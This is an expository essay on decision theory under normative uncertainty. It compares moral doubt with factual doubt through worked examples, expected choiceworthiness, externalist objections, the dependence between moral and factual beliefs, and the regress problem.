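# Uncertainty about what is good and uncertainty about what will happen: should an agent treat them alike?

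## Two kinds of uncertainty and where the line between them falls

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know something relevant to the choice. Traditionally the unknown is a fact, such as whether it will rain or whether a bridge will hold, so the agent does not know which outcome an option will produce. Philosophers call this empirical uncertainty. An agent can also know every relevant fact and still be unsure how valuable or how right an option is, which is normative uncertainty. The main case is moral uncertainty, or doubt about what morality requires, but people can also be uncertain about what is prudent or what makes a belief reasonable.

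Since about 2000, a growing number of philosophers and a few economists have asked how an agent should act when it is uncertain about values. The most prominent answer is to apply the rule that decision theory already recommends for uncertainty about facts. The merit of that answer depends on how alike the two kinds of uncertainty are, and to judge that we need a way to tell them apart.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example of empirical uncertainty in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* builds its discussion on it. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. She has no doubts about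 values. She wants John to live and, if possible, to have clear skin.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone with moral doubts who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by telling a lie. Suppose she knows exactly what will follow if she lies and if she tells the truth, but does not know whether lying for such a reason is wrong. Learning more about the awkwardness would not resolve her doubt. She puts a third of her belief in Kantian deontology, on which truthfulness is a duty that convenience cannot override, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, in this case the lie.

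### Averaging over outcomes

An outcome is a way things may turn out once Jill has chosen. Its description should contain whatever might matter to the choice, including the act itself and the motive behind it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A utility is a number attached to an outcome, and it is higher when there is more reason to bring that outcome about. The expected utility of an option A adds up the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

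EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where P(O | A) is the probability that A leads to outcome O. Expected utility theory is the view that an agent ought to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns utilities to the outcomes in Jill's case, with 100 for a perfect cure, −100 for John's death and 90 for partial relief. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. If drug A is certain to bring partial relief, its expected utility is 90, so Jill should prescribe it. B would be the better choice only if she were more than 95% sure that it was the cure.

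Drug A is also the only option that Jill knows is not the best, while B and C each have an even chance of being best. A rule that told her to pick whatever is most likely to be best would therefore have her choose B or C, which is reckless. She has to weigh how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, and expected utility theory is the simplest way to do that.

Utility differs slightly from value. Baker illustrates the difference with an offer of $49 for certain or a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. Someone who maximizes expected dollars must take the toss, which is worth $50 on average. Someone who maximizes expected utility may take the $49, because utility can be any increasing function of the money, including one that reflects a dislike of risk.

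### Averaging over values

To treat the liar's problem in the same way, one needs something to put in place of outcomes and something to put in place of utilities. In place of outcomes come value hypotheses, meaning complete ways of valuing options that the agent thinks might be correct. A moral theory is one kind of value hypothesis. In place of utilities comes choiceworthiness, the strength of the reason to choose an option according to a given hypothesis. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

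EC(A) = Σ C(h) × CW(A, h)

where C(h) is the agent's credence in hypothesis h and CW(A, h) is the choiceworthiness of A if h is correct. The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, directs the agent to an option for which this average is highest. Baker understands the original form of MEC as a rule about value rather than utility, so it corresponds to taking the coin toss.

Baker's illustrative numbers for the lie are these:

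| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Truth-telling averages (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and lying averages (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. MEC therefore favours telling the truth, although the agent is two thirds confident that she ought to lie. The gap between the two options is 110 points if Kantian deontology is correct and one point if utilitarianism is, so MEC favours the truth at any credence in Kantian deontology above 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. This result depends on the assumption that a point on one theory is the same size as a point on the other, and whether anything could make such a comparison true is one of the main disputes about MEC.

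The liar has no safe option like Jill's drug A. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives a version of Jackson's case that does have a safe option but in which the doubt is moral. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at a welfare level of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, at 100. If Susan splits the vial, each survives at 49. Susan knows all of this and is certain that welfare should be added up. But she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's.

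If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, giving the vial to Anne scores 50, splitting it scores 49 and giving it to Charlotte scores 0. If her welfare counts in full, the scores are 50, 98 and 100. With equal credence in each hypothesis, the averages are 50, 73.5 and 50. Splitting the vial is not the best option on either hypothesis, but it is still sensible, apparently for the same reason that drug A was. MacAskill and colleagues take this resemblance as a reason to treat the two uncertainties alike. The resemblance is suggestive, but equal credences, modest stakes and a shared scale of human welfare make this case about as favorable to the comparison as possible.

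### Which "ought"

Both examples rely on a sense of "ought" in which people can be right to choose something they know is not best. In another sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. This objective ought depends on the facts, whether or not anybody knows them. Jill cannot act on it, and nobody would blame her for prescribing A.

What she ought to do in the belief-relative sense depends on her own credences. In the evidence-relative sense, it depends on how probable things are given her evidence. The two can differ when she has reasoned badly. Suppose the trial reports clearly show that B is the cure, but she has misread them as favoring A. Then she ought to prescribe A in the belief-relative sense and B in the evidence-relative sense. Philosophers disagree about whether one of the three senses is the real "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the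 philosopher Andrew Sepielli's labels for the two camps. "Debaters" think that "ought" has a single meaning and argue over which it is, while "dividers" accept several.

In one sense of "ought", what an agent ought to do depends on her beliefs about drugs but not on her moral beliefs. Some philosophers hold that this is the only sense worth having, and that moral beliefs never bear on what one ought to do. MEC presupposes that they do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that Susan's case requires a separate sense of the word. Splitting the vial is wrong on both of the moral theories she takes seriously. If "ought" had only one sense, concluding that she ought to split it would contradict both theories and force her to revise her moral views, which she plainly doesn't have to do. MacAskill and colleagues call the option that a rational and conscientious person with Susan's beliefs would prefer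 "appropriate", and leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones she has or the ones she should have.

The problem is much older than this vocabulary. Catholic theologians wrote about it at length, including Bartolomé de Medina in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. In the seventeenth century, the stricter Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits held that one may act if the principle permitting the act is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Both rules use probabilities and ignore stakes. Under the Jesuit rule, Baker's liar may lie, because the principle permitting the lie has a probability of two thirds and the one forbidding it one third. The Jansenist rule excludes both of her options, since each has a real chance of being wrong. Interest revived towards the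 end of the twentieth century, notably in writing on the ethics of abortion, and became sustained after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000. Twenty years later, MacAskill and colleagues still described their own book as only the second modern one on the subject.

### Outcomes and valuations as pairs

Each case so far has involved only one kind of uncertainty, but real choices usually involve both. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give what may be the simplest model that separates the two. In their model, a "world" pairs an outcome, which settles all empirical questions, with a valuation, a function that assigns a value to each option and settles all normative questions. Jill is uncertain about the outcome, and the liar about the valuation.

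If option a leads to outcome x with probability a(x), and the agent has credence C(v) in valuation v, the probability of the world (x, v) is a(x) × C(v). Suppose the liar gives her lie a 3/4 probability of working, and has credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology and 2/3 in utilitarianism. Lying then leads to one of four worlds. The probability is 1/4 that the lie works and Kantian deontology is correct, 1/12 that it fails and Kantian deontology is correct, 1/2 that it works and utilitarianism is correct, and 1/6 that it fails and utilitarianism is correct.

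Multiplying the probabilities assumes that learning one half of a world tells the agent nothing about the other half. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong if God exists, and often harmless if not, violates this assumption, because learning whether God exists would change her valuations. She could still use the pairs, but she would need a probability for each pair as a whole. An outcome may also contain more than consequences. If its description recorded only how awkward the evening was, it would leave out the lie, and a valuation on which lying is wrong in itself could not be applied. Dietrich and Jabarian therefore allow outcomes to include intentions and context.

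Dietrich and Jabarian also divide normative uncertainty into doubt about a principle and doubt about a parameter. Someone torn between a utilitarian and a deontological valuation is unsure of the principle. Someone who is sure that benefits to the worse off deserve extra weight, but not how much, is unsure of a parameter. Their other examples of parameters are the degree of inequality aversion and the rate at which to discount the future. Statisticians draw a similar distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing the value of a coefficient inside a model. The similarity is limited, because data can help estimate a coefficient, but a survey of incomes can't show how much extra weight the poor deserve. Parameter doubts are still easier to handle in one respect, because, as Dietrich and Jabarian note, comparing value across valuations is easier to justify when the valuations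 are of similar type.

### Why not call it all uncertainty about the state of the world?

An economist might question whether a second category is needed. In the standard model of choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, an act fixes a consequence for each state of the world. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, retell his example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. She knows what each act would lead to if the egg is good and if it is rotten, and how much she would mind each result. She is uncertain only about the state of the egg. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts meet certain conditions, she chooses as though she assigned probabilities to the states and utilities to the consequences and maximized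 expected utility.

One could try to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike by enlarging the states. If "the egg is rotten" can be a state, so can "the egg is rotten and wasting food is a serious wrong." Normative doubt would then be doubt about which enlarged state is actual, and Savage's theorem would cover both kinds of uncertainty.

Dietrich and Jabarian reject this on formal grounds. In Savage's theory, a consequence has the same utility in every state. That no longer holds if the states include moral information, because a discarded egg then has one utility in the states where waste is wrong and another in the states where it is not. A more permissive theory lets utilities vary with the state, as the utility of an umbrella varies with the weather, but they argue that it does not help. The enlarged state already contains the value of every consequence, including the discarded egg,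 rather than merely influencing how the cook values it. Standard theory has two independent ingredients, beliefs about states and values placed on consequences, and if the states determine the values, only beliefs are left.

Savage's theorem is hard to apply if we move the moral information into the consequences. The cook's consequence would then be "an egg wrongly discarded", which has the same utility wherever it occurs. But the theorem requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. Some of those assignments would give her a wrongly discarded egg in a state where discarding eggs is not wrong, and it is hard to see what it would mean to have a preference about that.

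Dietrich and Jabarian have shown only that a particular reduction fails, and they explicitly leave aside whether normative doubt is about objective, subjective or constructed facts. Their argument is compatible with the view that there are moral facts and that one can be ignorant of them much as one can be ignorant of chemistry. It also doesn't affect the arithmetic of MEC. Baker's table has theories where Savage would have states, and the averages can still be calculated because the choiceworthiness numbers are given at the start and don't have to be derived from preferences. But a defender of MEC cannot cite Savage's theorem as proof that averaging is also right for values. That proof would need its own axioms, and Dietrich and Jabarian credit the philosopher Stefan Riedener with an attempt to provide them.

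Bradley and Drechsler are more willing to convert one kind of uncertainty into another. They classify uncertainty by its nature (whether it concerns what is possible, what is the case or what is desirable) and separately by its severity. An agent with mild uncertainty has enough information for a precise judgement, one with severe uncertainty can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and one in ignorance has no information on which to base a judgement. They argue that an agent can often turn doubts about value into doubts about the state of the world, but only by making the doubts about the state more severe. Jill's credence of one half has a clear basis, since nothing she knows favours either drug. If her states also had to specify how bad a patient's death is compared with a lingering rash, she could assign them precise probabilities only by first finding precise credences for moral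 claims, and few people would trust such figures.

How severe an uncertainty is and what kind it is are separate matters, so a question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it is empirical or normative. We may have no idea how an untested coin is biased, though that is an empirical question. Hardly anyone doubts the normative claim that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

### Cases that look mixed

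The model of pairs suggests testing a doubt by describing the outcome in as much factual detail as possible, without words that already grade it. Doubt that goes away as detail is added is empirical, and doubt that remains is normative. Dietrich and Jabarian's example of a vaccination policy involves both kinds. Whether the vaccine will make the population better off is an empirical question. Even if it certainly will, and every other effect is known too, a health institution can still be unsure whether compulsory vaccination is worth overriding the will of the many citizens who do not want it.

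Whether a fish's pain matters involves at least two questions. One is whether fish feel pain, and if so how intensely and for how long. The other is how much pain of that intensity counts when a fish has it. The first question is factual even if no experiment ever settles it. We can't observe what a fish feels, which makes our uncertainty severe in Bradley and Drechsler's sense, but not moral. Susan faces only the second question, because she knows exactly how much welfare Charlotte has and is unsure only what it is worth.

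Keeping the questions separate matters because people can reach the same credence for very different reasons. Suppose three people are each 30% confident that a fish's pain matters. The first is certain that all pain counts and 30% confident that fish feel any. The second is certain that fish feel pain and 30% confident that it counts. The third is 60% confident that they feel it and, independently, 50% confident that it would count if they did. If the stakes are otherwise the same, a plain average over worlds gives all three the same advice, whereas a rule that is more cautious about one kind of doubt than the other would not. New findings about the nervous systems of fish could also greatly change the first and third person's credences without affecting the second's. Vocabulary can blur the division too. If "suffering" means an experience that is bad in a way others have reason to prevent,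 then whether fish suffer is partly a moral question.

How heavily to discount the future is a parameter in Dietrich and Jabarian's list, and MacAskill and colleagues have an example in which it is purely normative. The members of a government know that a carbon tax would leave people now alive somewhat worse off and people in the future better off by more, and they do not know how to weigh the one group's interests against the other's. The discount rates that economists use in practice are mixtures. A standard formula, which goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

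r = δ + ηg

where r is the discount rate for consumption, g is the rate at which consumption per person will grow, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate at which a benefit loses value merely by coming later. The growth rate g is a matter of fact. The pure time preference δ is a matter of value, except that some economists add to it a yearly chance that humanity dies out, and that chance is factual. The term η is itself mixed. How much less an extra pound does for a rich person's well-being is a question for psychology, and how much priority a poor person's well-being deserves is a question for ethics.

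A benefit of 100 units a century from now is worth about 37 today at a discount rate of 1% and about 5 at 3%. Two officials might both use 3%, one because she sets δ at 3% and expects no growth, the other because she sets δ at zero, expects growth of 2% and puts η at 1.5. They will agree about the carbon tax. But if we record only that each is unsure about the discount rate, we miss that doubts about the first official's δ are about value, while doubts about the second's growth forecast are about fact.

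Attitudes to risk show that the test needs tightening. Dietrich and Jabarian include the correct degree of risk aversion among the things an agent may be normatively unsure of. Suppose two valuations match on how good a cure is and how bad a death is, and differ only in how much a gamble between the two should count against an option. Once John is cured, both valuations assign the outcome 100, and no difference remains. By the test as stated, the doubt was empirical, because it disappeared when the facts came in. But the valuations never differed over any fact about the drugs, only over what a prospect is worth while it is still uncertain. The factual description therefore has to cover the option as Jill faces it, with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Dietrich and Jabarian's model allows for this, since its valuations apply to risky options as well as to settled outcomes. With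 that correction, the doubt is normative, although it concerns how to respond to empirical uncertainty.

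## Whether uncertainty about values should guide action

Jill's choice of drug should depend on how likely she thinks each drug is to cure John. Philosophers disagree about whether the liar's choice should depend in the same way on how likely she thinks it is that lying is wrong. The argument that it should goes roughly like this:

1. An agent who does not know the relevant facts should choose in light of her credences about them.
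2. She also has credences about values, and these can reasonably fall short of certainty.
3. No difference between facts and values justifies using the one kind of credence and ignoring the other, or using the two differently.
4. So credences about values should enter a choice in the same way as credences about facts.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this position the Analogical View. MEC is one prominent form of it. In the liar's case, MEC gave the same verdict as the less likely theory because more was at stake if that theory was true. Makins compares such reasoning to wearing a seat belt when one doesn't expect a crash.

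The argument is for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, whether or not that means averaging over the possibilities. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the right rule for factual uncertainty might give extra weight to bad outcomes. If it does, they would give extra weight to bad moral possibilities too.

The conclusion also combines the claim that credences about values matter at all with the claim that they matter in the same way as credences about facts. An example from MacAskill and colleagues supports only the first claim. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering the foie gras seems to be a mistake, even without assigning any numbers. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017)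 bases the first claim on an "enkratic" conception of rationality, on which the rational choice depends on the agent's own beliefs about how choiceworthy her options are. On this view, ordering the foie gras would be irrational for Jane because she believes it might be worse and cannot be better.

### Whether moral doubts are credences like any others

One reason to doubt our moral views is that ethics is difficult, and thoughtful people who have considered the same questions for just as long disagree. Another is that people are overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which subjects who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can measure the error rate of moral beliefs this way, but there is little reason to expect it to be lower.

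One might object that fundamental moral truths, unlike facts about the weather, are necessary. If utilitarianism is true, there was never any chance of its being false. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer is also necessary, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7 and be willing to pay up to ten cents for the bet. This reply conflicts with standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every necessary truth. They acknowledge that the theory needs revising and point out that uncertainty about mathematics already requires the revision.

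A more radical response is that a rational agent would never be uncertain about which normative theory is true, perhaps because such truths can be known by reflection alone. If so, the evidence-relative "ought" never needs to account for moral doubt. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski attributes something like this view to Brian Hedden and Ralph Wedgwood, but finds it hard to believe. Getting morality right probably requires reasonably accurate moral intuitions, which a rational person may lack. Arguments for related claims don't establish the view either. Michael Titelbaum has argued that it is irrational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires, but someone who divides her credence equally between two moral theories need not have any false beliefs. Even if the response were correct, the belief-relative "ought" would still have to account for moral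 doubt.

### Looking for a relevant difference

The premise that moral and empirical uncertainty don't differ in any relevant way is mostly a challenge to find a difference. As Makins notes, we don't use one decision theory for the weather and others for elections and financial markets, so using a special one for morality would need a justification. The philosopher Luca Zanetti replies that specialists do sometimes separate kinds of uncertainty. Risk analysts, for example, often treat the randomness of a process differently from their own ignorance about it. Treating moral doubt separately would therefore have precedents, but we would still need to find what justifies it.

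MacAskill and colleagues also argue that moral and factual uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. In their example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she does not know whether chickens are persons. She also does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person in the moral sense. If only factual doubt mattered, whether she may order the chicken could depend on which doubt she has, and she might have reason to spend a lot of effort finding out. They think this would be bizarre.

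Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, is less troubled by the example. Most theories make the right choice depend on how strong one's credences are, so it can already be worth investigating one's own state of mind. Those who think moral doubt is irrelevant also don't assume that agents can always discover what they ought to do. Zanetti questions whether the case is possible, because someone torn between moral theories must know what the theories are and what they prescribe. This doesn't seem to rule the case out, since a person can be 30% confident that a fish's pain matters without having worked out how much of her doubt is about fish. Still, the example shows at most that ignoring moral doubt has an odd consequence.

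Makins points out that the numbers in decision theory and in MEC represent different things. Decision theory usually starts from an agent's own ends, so Jill's utilities reflect how much she wants John to be cured. MEC's numbers come from the moral theories, regardless of what the agent wants. Makins would repair the analogy by using how much the agent desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true. The two approaches give the same results for people MacAskill and colleagues call morally conscientious, who prefer doing right to doing wrong and care more about serious wrongs than minor ones. The results differ for someone who would not mind doing wrong. MacAskill and colleagues say that when such a person takes a grave moral risk, she falls short of a moral ideal, because a conscientious person with her credences would not take it. That sounds right as moral criticism, but it doesn't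 show that she has failed to pursue her own ends.

One can also hold that moral beliefs should guide action, but not in the same way as factual ones. On the view known as My Favorite Theory, an agent should follow whichever moral theory she finds most credible and ignore the rest, however much is at stake on them. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes her choice depend on how she divides up her theories. Suppose Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% credence in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to benefits to the worse off and differ only slightly in how much. Her favorite theory is then utilitarianism, and she would have to follow it even where all 98 others agree that she should not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson, formerly one of the view's main defenders, gave it up in 2022 after finding that it can recommend a series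 of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

### The externalist objections

The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that an agent's moral credences affect what she ought to do. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what she ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on the moral principles that are actually true. Jill's uncertainty about the drugs therefore affects what she ought to do, but Susan's uncertainty about the value of a chimpanzee's welfare does not. If Charlotte's welfare matters as much as Anne's, Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial, even though she has no way of knowing that their welfare matters equally.

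Weatherson thinks the two kinds of uncertainty involve different motivations. Jill can take her factual uncertainty into account just by caring about John. To take moral uncertainty into account, an agent has to care about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He regards this as a kind of fetish, because good people care about what makes acts wrong, such as suffering and broken promises, rather than wrongness as such. Externalists often cite Huckleberry Finn. Huck is convinced that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but compassion leads him to help Jim instead, and many readers admire him for ignoring his moral beliefs.

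MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on earlier papers by Krister Bykvist, reply that a good person cares both about rightness and about what makes acts right or wrong. Someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would someone who became convinced that a practice was wrong and did not begin to care about whatever made it wrong. A conscientious person's concern for particular features of an act matches her beliefs about how much they matter. If Susan is like this, she cares about Charlotte's welfare because it may well be important, and she does not have to think of Charlotte as a means of avoiding wrongdoing. In Huck's case, they distinguish between how well his motives fit his moral beliefs and how well they fit what actually matters. We can judge him on both counts, just as we can say that a person deceived by an evil demon reasons well but knows very little.

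Andrew Sepielli, like Bykvist, uses a concession of Weatherson's against him. Weatherson allows that it isn't fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free riding. But people can be uncertain about these more specific values too. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent torn between two theories of virtue. Compassion is a virtue on both, while machismo is a virtue on one and a vice on the other. She can act compassionately, which is right on either theory, or risk acting with machismo. If taking that risk would be unreasonable, her uncertainty about values affects what it is reasonable for her to do. Podgorski credits Sepielli with the further point that if beliefs about rightness had no bearing on what we ought to do, it would be a mystery why moral reflection had any practical use.

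Weatherson also tests the argument on self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that appreciating beauty would be good for him anyway. Weatherson sees no mistake in going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take up time Bob could enjoy in other ways. They think that if he had two equally easy routes home, he should take the one past beautiful buildings. Intuitions about Bob are weak either way. MacAskill and colleagues have a stronger example in Rebecca, who thinks it equally likely that a good life consists of pleasure and that it consists of self-realization. She can have a life devoted to either, or one with almost as much of each as she could possibly have. Choosing the mixed life seems obviously sensible, although she knows it isn't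 the best life on either theory.

Harman objects that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do in the way that factual beliefs do, moral ignorance would seem to excuse people as factual ignorance does. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a mislabeled bottle has an excuse, because she did not know what was in it. By the same reasoning, someone who was certain that an atrocity was right would deserve no blame for it, which Harman thinks is plainly false. In her view, believing that a wrong act is required already involves caring too little about what makes it wrong.

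MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. They think Susan is blameless because she considered all the evidence and moral arguments available to her and still could not settle the question. Sepielli favors an evidence-relative "ought", on which a fanatic who has become certain against the evidence can't appeal to his confidence. MacAskill and colleagues would say that a careful person whose moral evidence was thoroughly misleading has done all we can expect of her, but Harman would disagree. Even if Harman is right about blame, moral beliefs may still matter to what people ought to do, because a person can choose sensibly given her beliefs and still deserve criticism for having them.

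Hedden argues that no workable rule could take moral credences into account. Any plausible rule would have to compare how much is at stake on rival moral theories, which he thinks is impossible. If he is right, we can't treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. But Jane can choose the risotto without comparing stakes, since no theory she takes seriously ranks it below the foie gras. Hedden's objection is therefore much stronger against MEC than against the bare claim that moral credences matter.

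### When moral and factual beliefs depend on each other

Podgorski argues that ignoring moral beliefs leads to bad advice when an agent's beliefs about the facts depend on them. In his example, a friend who is wiser than you spends her Saturdays volunteering for the cause she judges worthiest. If you became convinced that relieving poverty matters most, you would be more inclined to look for her at the homeless shelter.

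He builds his argument on a more fanciful case. An angel, who knows what is good and never lies about its gifts, gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She shakes the box and can tell from the squeal that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. Opening the box will release the creature. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, these values are swapped. Because she trusts the angel, she knows that the box contains an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true. In a second version, an equally honest devil promises something very bad, so the box contains a buzzip if A is true and an azzip if B is true.

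| | If A is true (credence 1/2) | If B is true (credence 1/2) | Score when moral beliefs are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the angel's box | azzip, +1 | buzzip, +1 | −0.5 |
| Open the devil's box | buzzip, −2 | azzip, −2 | −0.5 |
| Leave the box closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is true. An externalist who maximizes expected value takes the values from A and the probabilities from Heloise's beliefs about the creatures. Heloise thinks each creature is equally likely, so opening the angel's box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it closed has a value of 0, so the rule recommends leaving it closed. Yet Heloise knows that opening the box would be worth +1 whichever theory is true, so the rule recommends an option she is certain is morally worse.

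A different attitude to risk would not help. Heloise has the same credences about the creatures in both versions, so a rule based only on those credences must treat the angel's box and the devil's box the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

Many rules that do take moral beliefs into account make the same mistake. Suppose Heloise first works out the expected value of opening the angel's box on each theory, using her overall credences about the creatures, and then averages the results. She gets −0.5 on both theories, so the average is −0.5. This calculation treats the theory and the creature as independent. In terms of Dietrich and Jabarian's pairs, it gives each of the four combinations of theory and creature a probability of 1/4, when two should have 1/2 and the other two 0. Podgorski corrects this by evaluating the options on each theory with the credences Heloise would have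 if that theory were true. Opening the angel's box then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and opening the devil's scores −2.

Externalists could attempt a similar correction by using Heloise's credences conditional on the moral theory that is actually true. This gives the right answers about both boxes, but Podgorski thinks that it fails elsewhere. In his example, Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, while Tom believes, correctly in the story, that only pleasure and suffering matter. Tom suggests that they steal a neighbor's book, which both are highly confident contains all the moral truths. If the book supports Tom's view, he will be pleased. If it doesn't, he will go on a rampage and cause a lot of distress. Huck expects the book to contradict Tom, so he thinks the theft is probably wrong and will probably cause suffering as well. Under the corrected rule, he should steal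 the book anyway, because conditional on the true theory, it will almost certainly support Tom. It is hard to see why Huck would follow this rule, except out of malice or confusion.

Robinson has a simpler defense of externalism. She thinks Podgorski's calculation leaves out what the angel said and that it tells the truth, both facts an externalist can use. If Heloise is certain of these facts, opening the angel's box is worth +1 with probability 1, and the calculation needs no theory of value. Robinson compares the case to a friend who offers you a pie. You don't know whether its name marks the delicious kind or the kind filled with exploding ink. If your friend is kind 90% of the time, and the two pies are worth +1 and −2, eating it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, whatever the bakery's naming system. Scoring the pie at −0.5 because the two names are equally likely would ignore what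 you know about your friend.

This is a good answer to the argument as Podgorski states it, but it depends on counting "the angel truthfully said that this would be good" as a purely factual claim. Robinson thinks dependence raises a more serious problem. Suppose I have an urgent message for Zoe, who is at the homeless shelter if one moral theory is true and probably helping her new neighbors if another is. I can reach only one place in time. An externalist will tell me to go where Zoe is more likely to be, but that depends on which theory I find more credible, so changing my moral credences would change what I ought to do. Robinson concludes that externalists can avoid this problem if they adopt a more careful account of what makes a doubt relevant. They must also stop defining factual and normative uncertainty simply as uncertainty about factual and normative truths, even though that is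 the most natural way to say which doubts they want to ignore.

### The regress

Suppose Susan is also unsure whether to follow MEC, which averages over moral hypotheses, or to act on the likeliest hypothesis. She could look for a rule for choosing between these rules, but she might doubt that one too. Weatherson uses this regress to argue against letting moral uncertainty guide action at all. Part of the case for letting it guide action was that people can't be guided by a moral theory when they don't know whether it is true, but they may not know whether MEC is correct either. If uncertainty always calls for another rule, Susan never reaches a decision. If the sequence stops at a rule that applies to her whether or not she believes it, it might as well have stopped at the true moral theory.

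The argument describes someone who is uncertain at every level at once, and MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it wouldn't follow that she could be uncertain at all of them together. People find it hard to understand what a fourth-level doubt would be, let alone to have one. MacAskill and colleagues sketch a procedure in which an agent moves up the levels until she reaches one at which she isn't uncertain, then follows the rule she finds there. An agent counts as not uncertain about a rule if she has never considered it, so two people with the same doubts about morality could get different advice because one had thought about the matter for longer. The procedure also applies to people who reject it. MacAskill and colleagues think this is unavoidable, since even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" is a rule that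 some people don't accept.

Sepielli responds by distinguishing orders of prescription. One order concerns what is rational for Susan given her doubts about morality, and the next concerns what is rational given her doubts about how to handle those doubts. Prescriptions of the two orders can differ without contradicting each other because they are about different questions. An agent can then get an answer at one order without first settling every order above it, although she may still wonder which answer to act on.

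One can also agree with Weatherson that some norm must apply regardless of belief, but deny that it has to be a moral theory. The norm might instead be that people should act in accordance with their beliefs about what they ought to do. Tarsney calls a position of this sort enkratic externalism. Jane would violate this norm by ordering the foie gras, whatever the truth about animals.

Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that an endless regress is harmless in some circumstances. He assumes that subjective choiceworthiness, meaning how choiceworthy an option is given the agent's uncertainty, has amounts, not just a ranking, and adds conditions too weak to single out any particular decision theory. Under these assumptions, the agent's hierarchy of doubts converges on a precise value for every act in any finite set. If the hierarchy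 extends to transfinite levels, weaker conditions are enough. The result covers uncertainty about decision theories and extends to moral uncertainty.

An example shows how convergence can work. Suppose an option scores 60 on one rule and 40 on another, and the agent is unsure how to combine the scores. She might take the plain average, which is 50, or give the lower score a weight of 0.6, which yields 48. If she is unsure between these as well, combining them in the same two ways gives 49 and 48.8, and then 48.9 and 48.88. The gap shrinks by a factor of ten each time, so it hardly matters at which level she stops. But if she were instead unsure whether to take the higher score or the lower one, she would still have 60 and 40 at every level. Convergence therefore depends on which ways of combining scores she is unsure between. It also assumes that the strength of reasons can be measured, which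 someone could deny.

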